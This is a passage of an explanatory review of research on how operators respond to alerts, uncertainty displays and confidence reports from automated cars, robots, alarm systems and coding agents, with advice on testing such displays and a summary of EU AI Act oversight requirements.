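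The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.61 points, against an average of 5.2. The planned path raised trust by about 16 points and the combined display by about 21, against an average of 46. The added trust is worrying because the car failed to deal with the hazard in every test event. Seeing the planned path may reassure drivers even when that path is dangerous. The combined display also produced lower awareness than the boxes alone, possibly because it was too cluttered.

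Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the events, and the displays had no significant direct effect on this. Wang, He and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. Their data fit that account, but drivers rated their awareness after each event, so avoiding a crash may have made them feel more aware. With 12 drivers per display, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate direct effect.

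People's impressions of a display are a poor guide to whether it makes them more aware of the situation. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight information displays with no display in an online study of 225 people. Abstract information improved people's ratings but not their objective awareness of the situation.

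Giving operators wrong reasons for an alert can slow their response. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) put 30 drivers in a simulator with a small talking robot that asked them to take over. Half the drivers heard only accurate information and took over in 1.54 seconds. The other half, for whom one piece of information in three was wrong, took 2.45 seconds. Taylor and colleagues think these drivers needed extra time to check the road for themselves.

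On the first drive, the robot gave its reasons with each request, and drivers who got inaccurate information complied about as often as those who got accurate information. On the second, it gave reasons only if the driver asked, and the group with inaccurate information complied less. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the automatic reasons kept drivers from noticing how unreliable the robot was. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. Every driver did the drives in this order, so they had had more time to notice the errors by the second. Drivers also refused only nine of about 240 requests across the experiment. And because the requests concerned real problems such as fog and roadworks, a driver who refused because the robot had a detail wrong wasn't necessarily making a better decision.

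### Before, during or after

In the studies reviewed in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, so there is little time to explain an alert. Study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021) tested the timing directly. In a simulator, 23 drivers played a number game on a tablet until a beep signaled them to take over, 15 seconds before a construction zone. The drivers tried four versions and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4.

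| What the driver got | Average rank |
| --- | --- |
| Notice and reason 15 seconds before the beep | 1.70 |
| Notice without a reason 15 seconds before the beep | 1.87 |
| Reason straight after the beep | 2.83 |
| Beep only | 3.61 |

The drivers clearly valued the early notice, but adding a reason to it made a difference small enough to be due to chance. A reason given after the beep did less well, and one driver said, "I forgot because the explanation distracted me." Wiehr and colleagues' example explanation is 35 words long and describes a red car that keeps changing lanes and a driver who may be ill or drunk. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, it takes 14 of the 15 seconds, so a shorter message might have done better. The study measured preferences and feelings rather than driving, and the drivers' trust in the system hardly differed between versions.

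A system can explain a danger in advance only if it can predict it in advance. Wiehr and colleagues admit that no car can predict half a minute ahead that someone nearby will run a red light. At the only tested threshold without false alarms, ProbGuard gave a third of a second of warning before the left-turn collision, which isn't enough time to say a single word.

The remaining option is to explain in advance what can go wrong. Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2020), in *Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers*, gave instructions to four groups of 24 people who had never used driving automation. Some read about the system's functions, for example that it "cannot recognize static objects on the road". Others read about scenes, such as a motorway lane closed because of objects on the road. Half of each set were also told explicitly that the system might fail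 to give an alert.

Drivers who had read scene descriptions intervened safely 95% of the time and took 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 88% and 2.3 seconds for those who had read functional descriptions. This is probably because a driver can recognise a closed lane at once, but has to work out that a traffic cone is a static object. Drivers who got the explicit warning about missed alerts along with the functional description still tended to rely on the system too much.

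All four groups got some explanation, so the experiment is better evidence on how to train people than on whether training works better than explaining in the moment. The main argument for training is that a driver can spend ten minutes on a lesson beforehand but has only two or three seconds in an emergency.

In *Explain It for Safety*, Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues similarly argue for splitting the explanation. In an emergency, a cyclist about to pull out in front of a car needs "Don't merge!" rather than a sentence about braking distances, and a detailed report can follow later. They also suggest preparing explanations while designing the system, so that it only has to select one when something happens. They offer no experiment to support this, and none of the driving studies above tested explanations given afterwards. Such explanations might matter most for false alarms. An operator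 who learns in the evening that the robot came back after nine minutes has a reason to take the next alert seriously, but without that information may remember only an interruption.

The user on the phone has six minutes, which is enough time to read one more line under the stove alert: "The stove is on and the robot has gone to the porch for a package." The state, the transition and the number of recorded runs can go in a log for anyone who wants them after the call.

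## What operators do when shown the risk

A user who reads the stove alert may still finish the phone call first. Researchers have tested how people respond to imperfect alarms, cars that display their uncertainty, robots that estimate their own chances of success, and coding agents whose mistakes may or may not be visible. None of these experiments gave operators a calibrated probability of a safety violation, so the evidence is indirect. The alarm experiments come closest, because participants often knew how likely an alarm was to be real.

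### When people ignore alarms

In a 1995 laboratory study by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were real, but clearly more slowly when only 25% were. This summary comes from *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), which also reports four new experiments on how often people ignore alarms altogether.

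In the study, 256 students ordered supplies and dealt with flagged containers in a simulated chemical plant, as in the alert-level experiments. The detector caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. These rates were the same for every group, but the share of faulty containers differed, so the detector's precision was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. After a practice round of 100 containers, the experimenters told the students the true figures.

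| Experiment | Students | Checking an alarm | Usual response at 10% precision | Usual response at 70% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56 | impossible | ignore it | repair the container |
| 2 | 80 | takes about 8 seconds | check it | check it |
| 3 | 60 | takes about 14 seconds | check it | check it |
| 4 | 60 | possible, but with an extra task to do | ignore it | repair without checking |

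In the first experiment, students whose alarms were right 10% of the time eventually answered about 16% of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten. This was sensible because a miss and a needless repair each lost them two points, so ignoring every alarm was the best policy when fewer than half were real. Another 16 students answered some alarms and skipped others, although they couldn't tell real alarms from false ones. When 30% of alarms were real, these students answered 47% on average. Answering 47% of alarms at random gives the right decision about 51% of the time, compared with 70% for ignoring every alarm.

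Higher stakes change the best policy, but they don't make it sensible to answer some alarms and ignore others. The household robot's 10% threshold implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a needless repair. At that ratio, the operator should answer every alarm from a system whose precision is above 10%. Manzey and colleagues recommend binding orders to respond to every alarm where operators can't check whether alarms are true and misses are far worse than false alarms. Airline pilots already have such orders for collision warnings.

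In the second experiment, students could open a picture that always showed whether the container was faulty, but they couldn't order supplies while they checked. None of the 32 students with the two least precise alarms ignored 90% of their alarms, and only two ignored more than half. Because they checked nearly every alarm, they made the right decision on 98% of alarms at 10% precision and 95% at 30%. Students with the 70% precision alarm made the right decision on 82%, because they repaired more containers without checking.

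Checking took time away from the other task. Students whose alarms were right at most half the time completed about 61 orders per round, compared with 75 in the first experiment. The first experiment had different students and a different bonus, but the drop is what one would expect given how long checks take.

Making each check nearly twice as long reduced checking only slightly, but adding a third task reduced it much more. At 10% precision, students went back to ignoring most alarms, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At 30% precision, checking was still the most common response. A designer who wants operators to check alerts should therefore probably worry more about how busy the operators are than about saving a few seconds per check.

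The lesson applies only partly to the stove alert. The picture of the container showed whether the alarm was right. A kitchen camera can confirm that the stove is on and the robot is away, but it can't show whether the robot will be back in time. Checking a prediction gives an operator a better estimate but not a definite answer, so operators may be less willing to take eight seconds to check.

### Trust or calculation

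Many researchers assume that people respond to an alarm because they trust it. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), tested this with 56 students. The students appear to be the same ones as in the first of the four experiments, so the two papers don't count as independent evidence.

After the practice round, the students estimated the alarm's precision and marked their trust in it on a line. Their estimates of precision had a correlation of 0.65 with how often they later answered alarms. Trust had a correlation of only 0.35, and didn't account for the link between perceived precision and behaviour. Trust was lowest for the alarm that was right half the time, and higher for the one that was almost always wrong. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the students were rating how predictable the alarm was. If so, a high trust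 rating in a survey doesn't mean people will act on the alarm.

The students' estimates were fairly accurate, but they overestimated the reliability of the 10% alarm and underestimated that of the 70% and 90% alarms. Stating the probability with each alert should correct this kind of error, and operators wouldn't have to learn the figure from a hundred examples.

Calculation doesn't fully explain how people respond to warnings, though. In Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students responded throughout the experiment to warnings that carried no valid information. They found these warnings especially hard to ignore when they were part of the reading the students had to judge.

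The students who could check alarms also considered more than points. Repairing a container on a 90% alarm and ignoring a 10% alarm both carry a 10% chance of a mistake, with the same penalty. Students usually accepted that chance when the mistake would be a needless repair, but checked when it would be a missed fault. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical-plant story may have made misses feel worse, or that people may find it easier to forgive themselves for following an alarm than for ignoring one. Either tendency would help with a stove alert, where a 14% risk is worth acting on.

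### When the alarm is silent

Operators also have to decide how much to rely on the monitor when it flags nothing, and a few misses can make them rely on it much less. In the second of the four experiments, students almost never checked an unflagged container when 2% of unflagged containers were faulty. When 7% were faulty, they checked about 40% of them. With the extra task in the fourth experiment, they checked only about 9%. A busy operator may therefore keep relying on a monitor that a less busy one would have started to double-check.

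It is less clear whether false alarms also make people distrust a system when it gives no alarm. Manzey and colleagues found no sign of this, but some other studies have. For *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer asked 72 students to find the digit 3 in blurry pictures with help from a cue. Its "target" and "no target" messages were each right 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Students lost 2 points for taking a second look and 10 for a wrong answer. The researchers told some students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

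The cancer story led to more second looks, mainly in the group whose cue gave many false alarms. Those students often looked again after both kinds of message. Wiczorek and Meyer take this as evidence that false alarms make people rely less on the absence of an alarm when the stakes feel high. That may be right, but the data support it only weakly, because the difference between the two kinds of message didn't vary significantly between the three cues. The evidence is stronger that people checked more when they believed a miss would matter, even though the points at stake were the same. This is another reason for an alert to name the violation instead of giving only a risk level.

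### Drivers who can see the car's uncertainty

Driving studies usually put people in a simulated automated car, give them another task, and then make them take over the driving. A driver can grab the wheel within a second and still swerve into the next lane, so it matters whether a study measured reaction time or how safely people drove afterwards.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, compared a car that showed an uncertain face in unclear situations with one that showed nothing. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol kept a longer time to collision. They also knew more about the car's fallibility, yet rated their trust in it higher.

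Helldin and colleagues, also in 2013, used seven bars to show the car's level of certainty. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) reports that drivers with the bars spent more time looking away from the road and doing other tasks, yet took over faster than drivers without them. A designer would hope for this result, in which people relax when they safely can and react when they must, but it also means that those drivers depended on the bars being right.

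Kunze and colleagues tested the dashboard heartbeat, whose rate rises as visibility falls, against no display. Their 34 drivers searched a tablet during a 20-minute drive through fog and were asked to take over at the end. The task was much the same in Kunze's later comparison of displays.

| Measure | With display | Without display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
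| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |

The differences in time to collision and sideways acceleration are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in reaction time could be. The display therefore made takeovers safer without making them reliably faster. Eye tracking showed that drivers with the display moved about a fifth of their gaze from the tablet to the road in the 40 seconds of thick fog before the request, which may explain the safer takeovers. Drivers without it could see the same fog, but their gaze and their trust in the car barely changed.

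Drivers who had the display reported more effort and solved fewer search tasks, even in clear weather, because they kept glancing down to see whether the number had changed. They looked at it for about 12% of their viewing time before the takeover. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep up this effort for long in a car that usually drives safely. This is partly why Kunze went on to test light and seat vibration.

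The displayed heart rate accurately measured visibility, which isn't the same as the probability of a crash. The only failure came in the thickest fog, when the displayed rate was highest, so the experiment didn't test what happens if the car fails while the rate is low. It also didn't compare the display with a simple instruction to watch the road in fog, which might have had some of the same benefit.

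Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, compared a continuous display of the car's reliability with a simple takeover request six seconds before a failure, and with no display. Both the continuous display and the request helped. Drivers with the continuous display seemed to take over sooner and better than those with the request, but this advantage appeared for failures that drivers could have anticipated from cues on the road. A continuous display gives people time to look for the cause of such failures. The advantage may not extend to a sudden failure with no outward sign.

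*Ambient Light Conveying Reliability Improves Drivers’ Takeover Performance without Increasing Mental Workload* (2022) tested a display that drivers can notice without looking at it. A strip of light around the windscreen turned from green to yellow, orange and red as the car became less reliable. Of the 42 drivers, most of them students, half had this light and half had one that showed only whether the car was driving itself. Each driver took over ten times.

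Both claims in the title need qualifying. The researchers measured performance by jerk, or how abruptly the car's acceleration changed. Averaged over all ten takeovers, the two groups were practically the same, but drivers without the reliability light drove less smoothly in the second half of the experiment while the others stayed steady. Questionnaires and brain recordings showed no difference in workload, but with 21 people per group a small difference could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also didn't analyse how well drivers did on their side task, although worse performance on a side task was one of the drawbacks for Kunze's drivers.

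Some of the light's alarms were false, so each colour's precision can be calculated from the programmed events. Yellow came on 24 times and led to a takeover 10 times, a precision of 42%. Orange led to a takeover 10 times out of 16 (63%), and red 10 times out of 12 (83%). Most drivers said they learned to ignore yellow and wait for orange, like the students who ignored yellow alerts in the alert-level experiments. By waiting, they lost three of the seven seconds of warning. The car never failed while the light was green, so this study also did not test the case in which relying on the display is dangerous.

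### Drivers who hear a percentage

In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), drivers were told in words that the car's recognition was 60%, 90% or 99% accurate. These figures describe the accuracy of the car's advice, not the risk of a crash, but they are the closest these driving experiments come to a displayed probability. Using a simulator on a computer monitor, 54 people pressed a key to choose whether to follow the car's suggestions on avoiding a possible collision, overtaking and choosing a route. The figures were true by design, but participants never saw the outcomes of their choices, so they could not check the accuracy figures for themselves.

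People followed the advice more often when the stated accuracy was higher, with a clear rise between 60% and 90%, but they still followed it less often than it was right. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the safe choice can be worth making even against good advice. In an earlier survey in the same paper, 315 people rated outcomes from −10 to 10. When there was a real collision to avoid, they rated avoiding it 9.53 points higher than failing to (5.57 against −3.96). When the road was clear, they rated driving on only 2.52 points higher than taking unnecessary avoiding action (2.77 against 0.25).

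Those ratings imply that avoiding is the better choice when the probability of a collision exceeds 2.52/(2.52 + 9.53), or about 21%. If a car with 60% accuracy signals that there is no need to avoid anything, the chance that it is wrong is about 40%, so a driver with these preferences should avoid anyway. At 90% accuracy, the driver should follow the advice. With enough time, people's choices came fairly close to this kind of calculation, falling about 15% short of the best possible result on Zhang, Hong and colleagues' measure of value.

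The 21% figure is a poor guide for designers, because few people would knowingly accept a one-in-five chance of a crash to save a few seconds. A rating scale that ends at −10 is probably too narrow to show how much worse a crash is than a delay, so a threshold based on such ratings would be far too high.

Time pressure removed most of the benefit of knowing the accuracy. In a second simulator study with 54 drivers, the car was always 90% accurate but gave people less time, in some trials only half a second. With less time, drivers tended to choose the cautious option whatever the car advised. People in the untimed study took 3.5 seconds on average to decide. An alert that leaves less time than that should give an instruction rather than a percentage, which the driver is unlikely to weigh.

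### Robots that report their confidence

McGuirl and Sarter showed pilots how confident a decision aid was as its confidence changed. Kunze and colleagues list this study among several aviation and military studies in which uncertainty information improved performance. In related work, robotics researchers have had the robot estimate its chances of success once, before the task begins.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) asked 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a map with hidden craters. They could let the robot drive, steer it themselves, or abort. Before some tasks, they read a line such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", which rated confidence on a five-level scale from "very bad" to "very good". The rating came from 100 simulated attempts at the same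 map for some people and was random for others.

People lost fewer robots with the simulated reports than with no report. They also aborted more often, so some of the robots they saved never reached the goal. A safety designer may want that, but losing fewer robots isn't the same as doing the task better. The effect was modest. The statistical test also treated every task as independent although each person did several, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

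People also did more of the steering when the reported confidence was low and let the robot drive when it was high. They tended to do this whether the report was accurate or random. Nobody had told them which it was, and they had little chance to find out in only a few tasks. A display can therefore change behaviour as its designer intended and still make things worse if the number it shows is wrong.

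Even the simulated reports may have misled some people. The experimenters made some robots choose half their moves at random, but the description of the method suggests that the simulations assumed normal driving. If so, the reports were too optimistic for those robots. Their drivers would have had good reason to ignore a confident report, and separate results showing how quickly they did so would have been useful.

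People's trust ratings changed a great deal with how the robot actually drove, but hardly at all with the reports. As with the alarms, people acted on the information without saying they trusted the machine more.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) summarises a similar experiment, in which 255 online supervisors approved or cancelled deliveries by a robot vehicle that had to escape a pursuer. They were penalised heavily for approving a delivery that ended in capture and lightly for cancelling one. One group saw the robot's assessment of the likely outcome, another saw its assessment of how well its planning software worked, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The supervisors who saw both completed more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust.

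This is a better result than fewer losses alone, because a supervisor can't complete more deliveries just by cancelling. It suggests people can use a forecast together with information about how good the forecaster is, at least when they have time to read both. Israelsen and colleagues report similar findings from a test with a physical robot. The same research group developed the reports and ran most of these studies, so an independent replication would be valuable.

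None of the robots reported a probability. Conlon's robot converted a calculated score into a word, and "good" covered half of the positive range. The reports also could not change after the robot set off. Conlon and colleagues warn that a report made in advance can become outdated during a longer task, a problem that monitoring during the task should solve.

### People who oversee AI agents

An operator who oversees a coding agent often has to judge finished work that looks fine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that automatic checks caught, and in two it had a defect that passed the checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

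Participants readily dealt with the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. The time they spent was a much better sign of whether they had fixed it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, though part of that gap is the time it takes to repair the code.

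A passing check, like an alarm that stays silent, suggested that nothing was wrong. Solutions to four of the six tasks passed at first, but two of those four had a defect, so a pass was wrong half the time. The chemical-plant students became wary when silence was wrong 7% of the time, but they knew that figure, whereas the programmers had only a general warning. Telling the programmers that half of the passing solutions were faulty might have made them look harder, but the experiment didn't test the effect of showing this or any other risk figure.

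Participants found 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out. The feedback may have helped, but they also had more practice by then. A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 result comes from only six people, so the drop may be much smaller than these numbers suggest.

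Even if a probability display prompts people to look harder, it may not show them where to look. The visible failures came with a comment that exposed the problem, but a reviewer shown "40% risk of a hidden defect" would still have to find the defect, which would depend heavily on skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

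Coding agents can also ask for permission before they run a command, much like an alert that requires a yes or no. Before their main study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. Interviewees described approving commands without examining them. Some did so deliberately on unimportant work, and others noticed only afterwards. The interviews can't show how common this is, or whether a risk estimate beside the request would change it.

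### What students in simulators can't show

Across these domains, people usually adjust their behavior to what a display shows. They answer precise alarms more often, watch the road when the car's display shows uncertainty, and take over from a robot when its displayed confidence is low. The robot experiment with random reports suggests they may do this just as readily when the display is wrong, so accuracy matters more as a display becomes more persuasive. The benefits shrink when people are busy or rushed, which is when many real alerts arrive.

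It is uncertain how well this holds outside the laboratory, mainly because the experiments present so many events in so little time. Students with the 10% alarm had about 42 alarms in a 13-minute round. The alarm on the household robot that breaks its rule on one trip in fifty would sound about 116 times in 1,000 trips, so at ten trips a day its owner would need about five weeks to hear as many alarms as those students did. By then the owner may have forgotten the stated precision, or turned the alarm off after an evening with several false alarms.

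Kunze and colleagues tried to be more realistic by including only one takeover, but they admit that even one in 20 minutes is far more than a real car should need. Their drivers had also just practised emergency manoeuvres and knew they were in an experiment. A driver who has had no trouble for three years may not look at the display at all.

Professionals should check more than students do because they know the system, have procedures to follow, and may lose their jobs over a missed violation. But they have also sat through many more false alarms, which could make them check less. Experts can also disagree with each other, as the satellite analysts did about the same 30 close approaches. Students in the chemical-plant experiment lose two points for missing a faulty container, and no experiment with those stakes can show what an experienced operator will do on a night shift when the monitor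 shows a 14% risk for the first time in a year.

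## Testing the display with operators and judging it ready

To learn what operators will do with the stove alert, a designer has to test it on them, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest test. If operators misread the number, an expensive simulator study will show that they made bad decisions but not why.

### Can operators say what the number means?

In a comprehension test, each operator reads the alert once, as they would in use, and then answers from memory in their own words. For the stove alert, the questions and correct answers might be:

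- What event does the 14% refer to? The robot staying away from the lit stove for more than ten minutes, not a fire.
- What period does it cover? The rest of this trip.
- What does it assume that you do? Nothing.
- If you ignored 100 alerts like this one, how many would end in a violation? About 14.

Testing with 20 people can reveal bad wording, but it is too small a test to show that the wording is good enough to approve. If all 20 answer correctly, up to 14% of operators could still misread the alert, at 95% confidence. If 60 people are tested and all answer correctly, that upper limit falls to 5%.

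### Do they decide better with it?

In the decision test, three groups of operators handle the same cases. One group gets no estimate, one gets only an alert, and one gets an alert with its probability. Without the alert-only group, the designer can't tell whether people reacted to the percentage or just to the phone vibrating. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* shows why this group matters. Its interface gave remote operators of automated vehicles the probability that a vehicle might need their help, along with a timer and a visual alert for stationary vehicles. According to the title, the reduction in unnecessary interventions came from the visual alert, not the probability.

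Some of the test cases need to show wrong estimates. For example, the designer can display 3% at a moment from which half of all simulated reruns end in a violation, or 40% at a harmless moment. In the online robot experiment, people followed random confidence reports about as readily as accurate ones, and a test with only accurate reports would have missed this. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, though this figure doesn't show how often the AI misled them. Wrong estimates should be rare in the test, or operators will learn to distrust a display that deserves more trust.

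Suppose operators miss 20% of violations with the alert alone, and the designer hopes that adding the probability will cut this to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the number of violations per display is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

This assumes 196 independent violations. If each operator faces ten, the results are not independent, because a careless operator tends to miss several. A modest correlation of 0.1 between one operator's results multiplies the requirement by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to 372 violations. That takes 38 operators per display, or 114 for all three. Having each operator use all three displays on different cases would take fewer people, but habits from one display could carry over to the next.

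### Are operator and monitor better together?

Even if a display improves an operator's decisions, the operator may still perform worse than an automatic stop. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Synergy, the most demanding of their three standards, requires the person and machine together to do better than either alone.

In the invented results below, 50 of 1,000 trips would end in a violation if nobody intervened, and every intervention works. A violation costs $10,000, as in the earlier threshold example.

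| | Violations | Interventions | Total cost at $50 per intervention | Total cost at $500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator without a monitor | 15 | 75 | $153,750 | $187,500 |
| Monitor that stops the robot itself | 5 | 245 | $62,250 | $172,500 |
| Operator with the monitor | 8 | 102 | $85,100 | $131,000 |

The operator with the monitor does better than the operator alone at either intervention price. But when interventions are cheap, the operator does harm by overruling correct alerts, and the designer should let the monitor act by itself. At $500 per intervention, the operator is worth having because they avoid 140 of the 200 unnecessary stops.

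The test should also record response time and workload. The designer should look at the slowest responses, because an average can hide them. If the robot can be called back only within the first six minutes, the display isn't safe when one user in ten takes eight minutes to respond, even if the average is two. The operator's performance on their other task is a useful check on workload questionnaires, since the drivers with the dashboard heartbeat solved fewer search tasks.

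### Why frequent violations flatter the display

A robot that breaks its rule on one trip in fifty would need about 500 trips to show one operator ten violations. Testers therefore make violations far more common than they are in actual use, which makes operators look more vigilant than they will be.

Psychologists call the underlying problem the low-prevalence effect. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited by *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which drivers watched road videos lasting a third of a second and reported whether there was a hazard. Even for the most dangerous quarter of the hazards, the miss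 rate was at least twice as high when 4% of videos contained a hazard as when 50% did. If the same ratios held for a display that passed its test with operators missing 10% of violations, they would miss 20% to 40% in use.

Those participants had to find the target themselves, whereas a monitor's alert is designed to get attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention, which a vibrating phone should interrupt. The effect is therefore probably worst for violations that the monitor doesn't flag. Responses to warnings may still be slower when hazards are rarer. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people responded to a hazard they had been warned about in 0.28 seconds when every trial contained a hazard and in 1.67 seconds when half did, although these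 were separate experiments that differed in other ways.

Telling people about the low-prevalence effect doesn't seem to prevent it. In one experiment that Song and Wolfe analysed, half of the 32 participants learned about the effect beforehand, and it affected them as much as the other half.

### Staged events

Because real weapons are rare in baggage, airports insert fictitious guns and explosives into the X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners afterwards which ones were fake. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a laboratory version in which students searched for a rare letter T or O among similar shapes. Adding staged targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms. Most of the gain came from the letter that made up 80% of the staged targets, which students detected 78.9%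 of the time, up from 70.5%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Drills that stage one kind of safety violation, such as a forgotten stove, may therefore do little to help an operator notice another, such as an open front door.

The benefit may not carry over. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found, according to its title, that staged cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier method of showing people bursts of frequent targets helped them find rare ones but also increased false alarms.

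Staged alerts, or drills, are a good way to measure vigilance. If a monitor gives a real alert about once a year, weekly drills yield 52 measurements over the same period. An operator who answers 47 of the 52 drills has a response rate of 90%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 96%. The software must cancel a drill the moment a real alert arrives, and analysts must keep drills out of the calibration data. Too many drills would also teach operators to assume that every alert is a drill.

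### Records to keep after release

| Record | What it allows the designer to check |
| --- | --- |
| Highest estimate on every run, with or without an alert | calibration, and whether the monitor flags more safe runs than a calibrated one could |
| Alert level, exact wording and software version | whether a change to the display changed behaviour |
| Response and the time it took | ignored alerts, and responses that came too late |
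| Outcome, including violations without an alert | misses and alert precision |
| Overrides of automatic actions, with the reason | whether operators know something that the monitor doesn't |

In the European Union, organisations that use a high-risk AI system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page on the AI Act. At ten trips a day, six months of the household robot's logs would contain about 36 violations. If a system averages one violation a year, six months of logs would have about a 60% chance of containing none, so its designer should keep them for much longer.

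### What a successful intervention hides

When the user calls the robot back and nothing happens, nobody knows whether the call prevented a violation. Suppose the monitor shows a 14% risk on each of 100 trips. The user calls the robot back on 80 of them and lets the other 20 continue because they look harmless, and two of those 20 end in a violation. The violation rate is 2% across all 100 trips and 10% across the 20 that continued. Neither rate is a fair test of the 14%, because the first counts every prevented violation as a false alarm and the second covers only trips that looked harmless.

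One remedy is to not act on an alert when the harm would be small. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a plant operator who has a spare pump ready and deliberately ignores a warning that a pump will fail, to learn whether the prediction is right. The operator can also check whether the system would still have warned of past failures with a higher threshold. That check shows which warnings a new threshold would lose, but it can't show what would have happened after an intervention.

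To check a 14% estimate after an intervention, the designer can restore the recorded moment in a simulator and run it many times without the intervention. If 15 of 100 reruns end in a violation, the estimate was about right, provided the simulated robot behaves like the real one.

Randomising the alert threshold avoids the need for a simulator. For each trip, the software picks a threshold of either 10% or 20% at random. When the estimate peaks between the two, chance decides whether the user gets an alert. Suppose this happens on 400 trips with an average estimate of 14%. Of the 200 trips without an alert, 28 (14%) end in a violation. The 95% interval is about 10% to 20%, so the estimate looks sound. Of the 200 with an alert, eight end in a violation. The alert therefore prevented about 70% of violations, a figure that includes trips on which users ignored it. A designer shouldn't withhold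 alerts about a lit stove, but could try this with users' consent on a rule about closing the fridge door. The results might not transfer to the stove, because people may respond differently when more is at stake.

### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's current requirements for human oversight. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Overseers must also be able to stop the system in a safe state, so a household robot can't simply halt where it is while the stove is lit.

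These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists late technical standards among the reasons complying had become harder than expected. A household robot isn't automatically high-risk. The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if it only offers convenience.

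Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a system to display a probability. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for a compliance check, and it lists confidence scores only as an example of information that might reduce automation bias.

The European standard for human oversight is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October. Its contents list includes reaction time, alert-triggered intervention, overload, and testing for automation bias. None of the headings mentions probability or calibration, though the text under them could. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is also a draft international standard. ISO's *Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) offers high-level guidance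 on monitoring drivers and intervening in partly automated cars.

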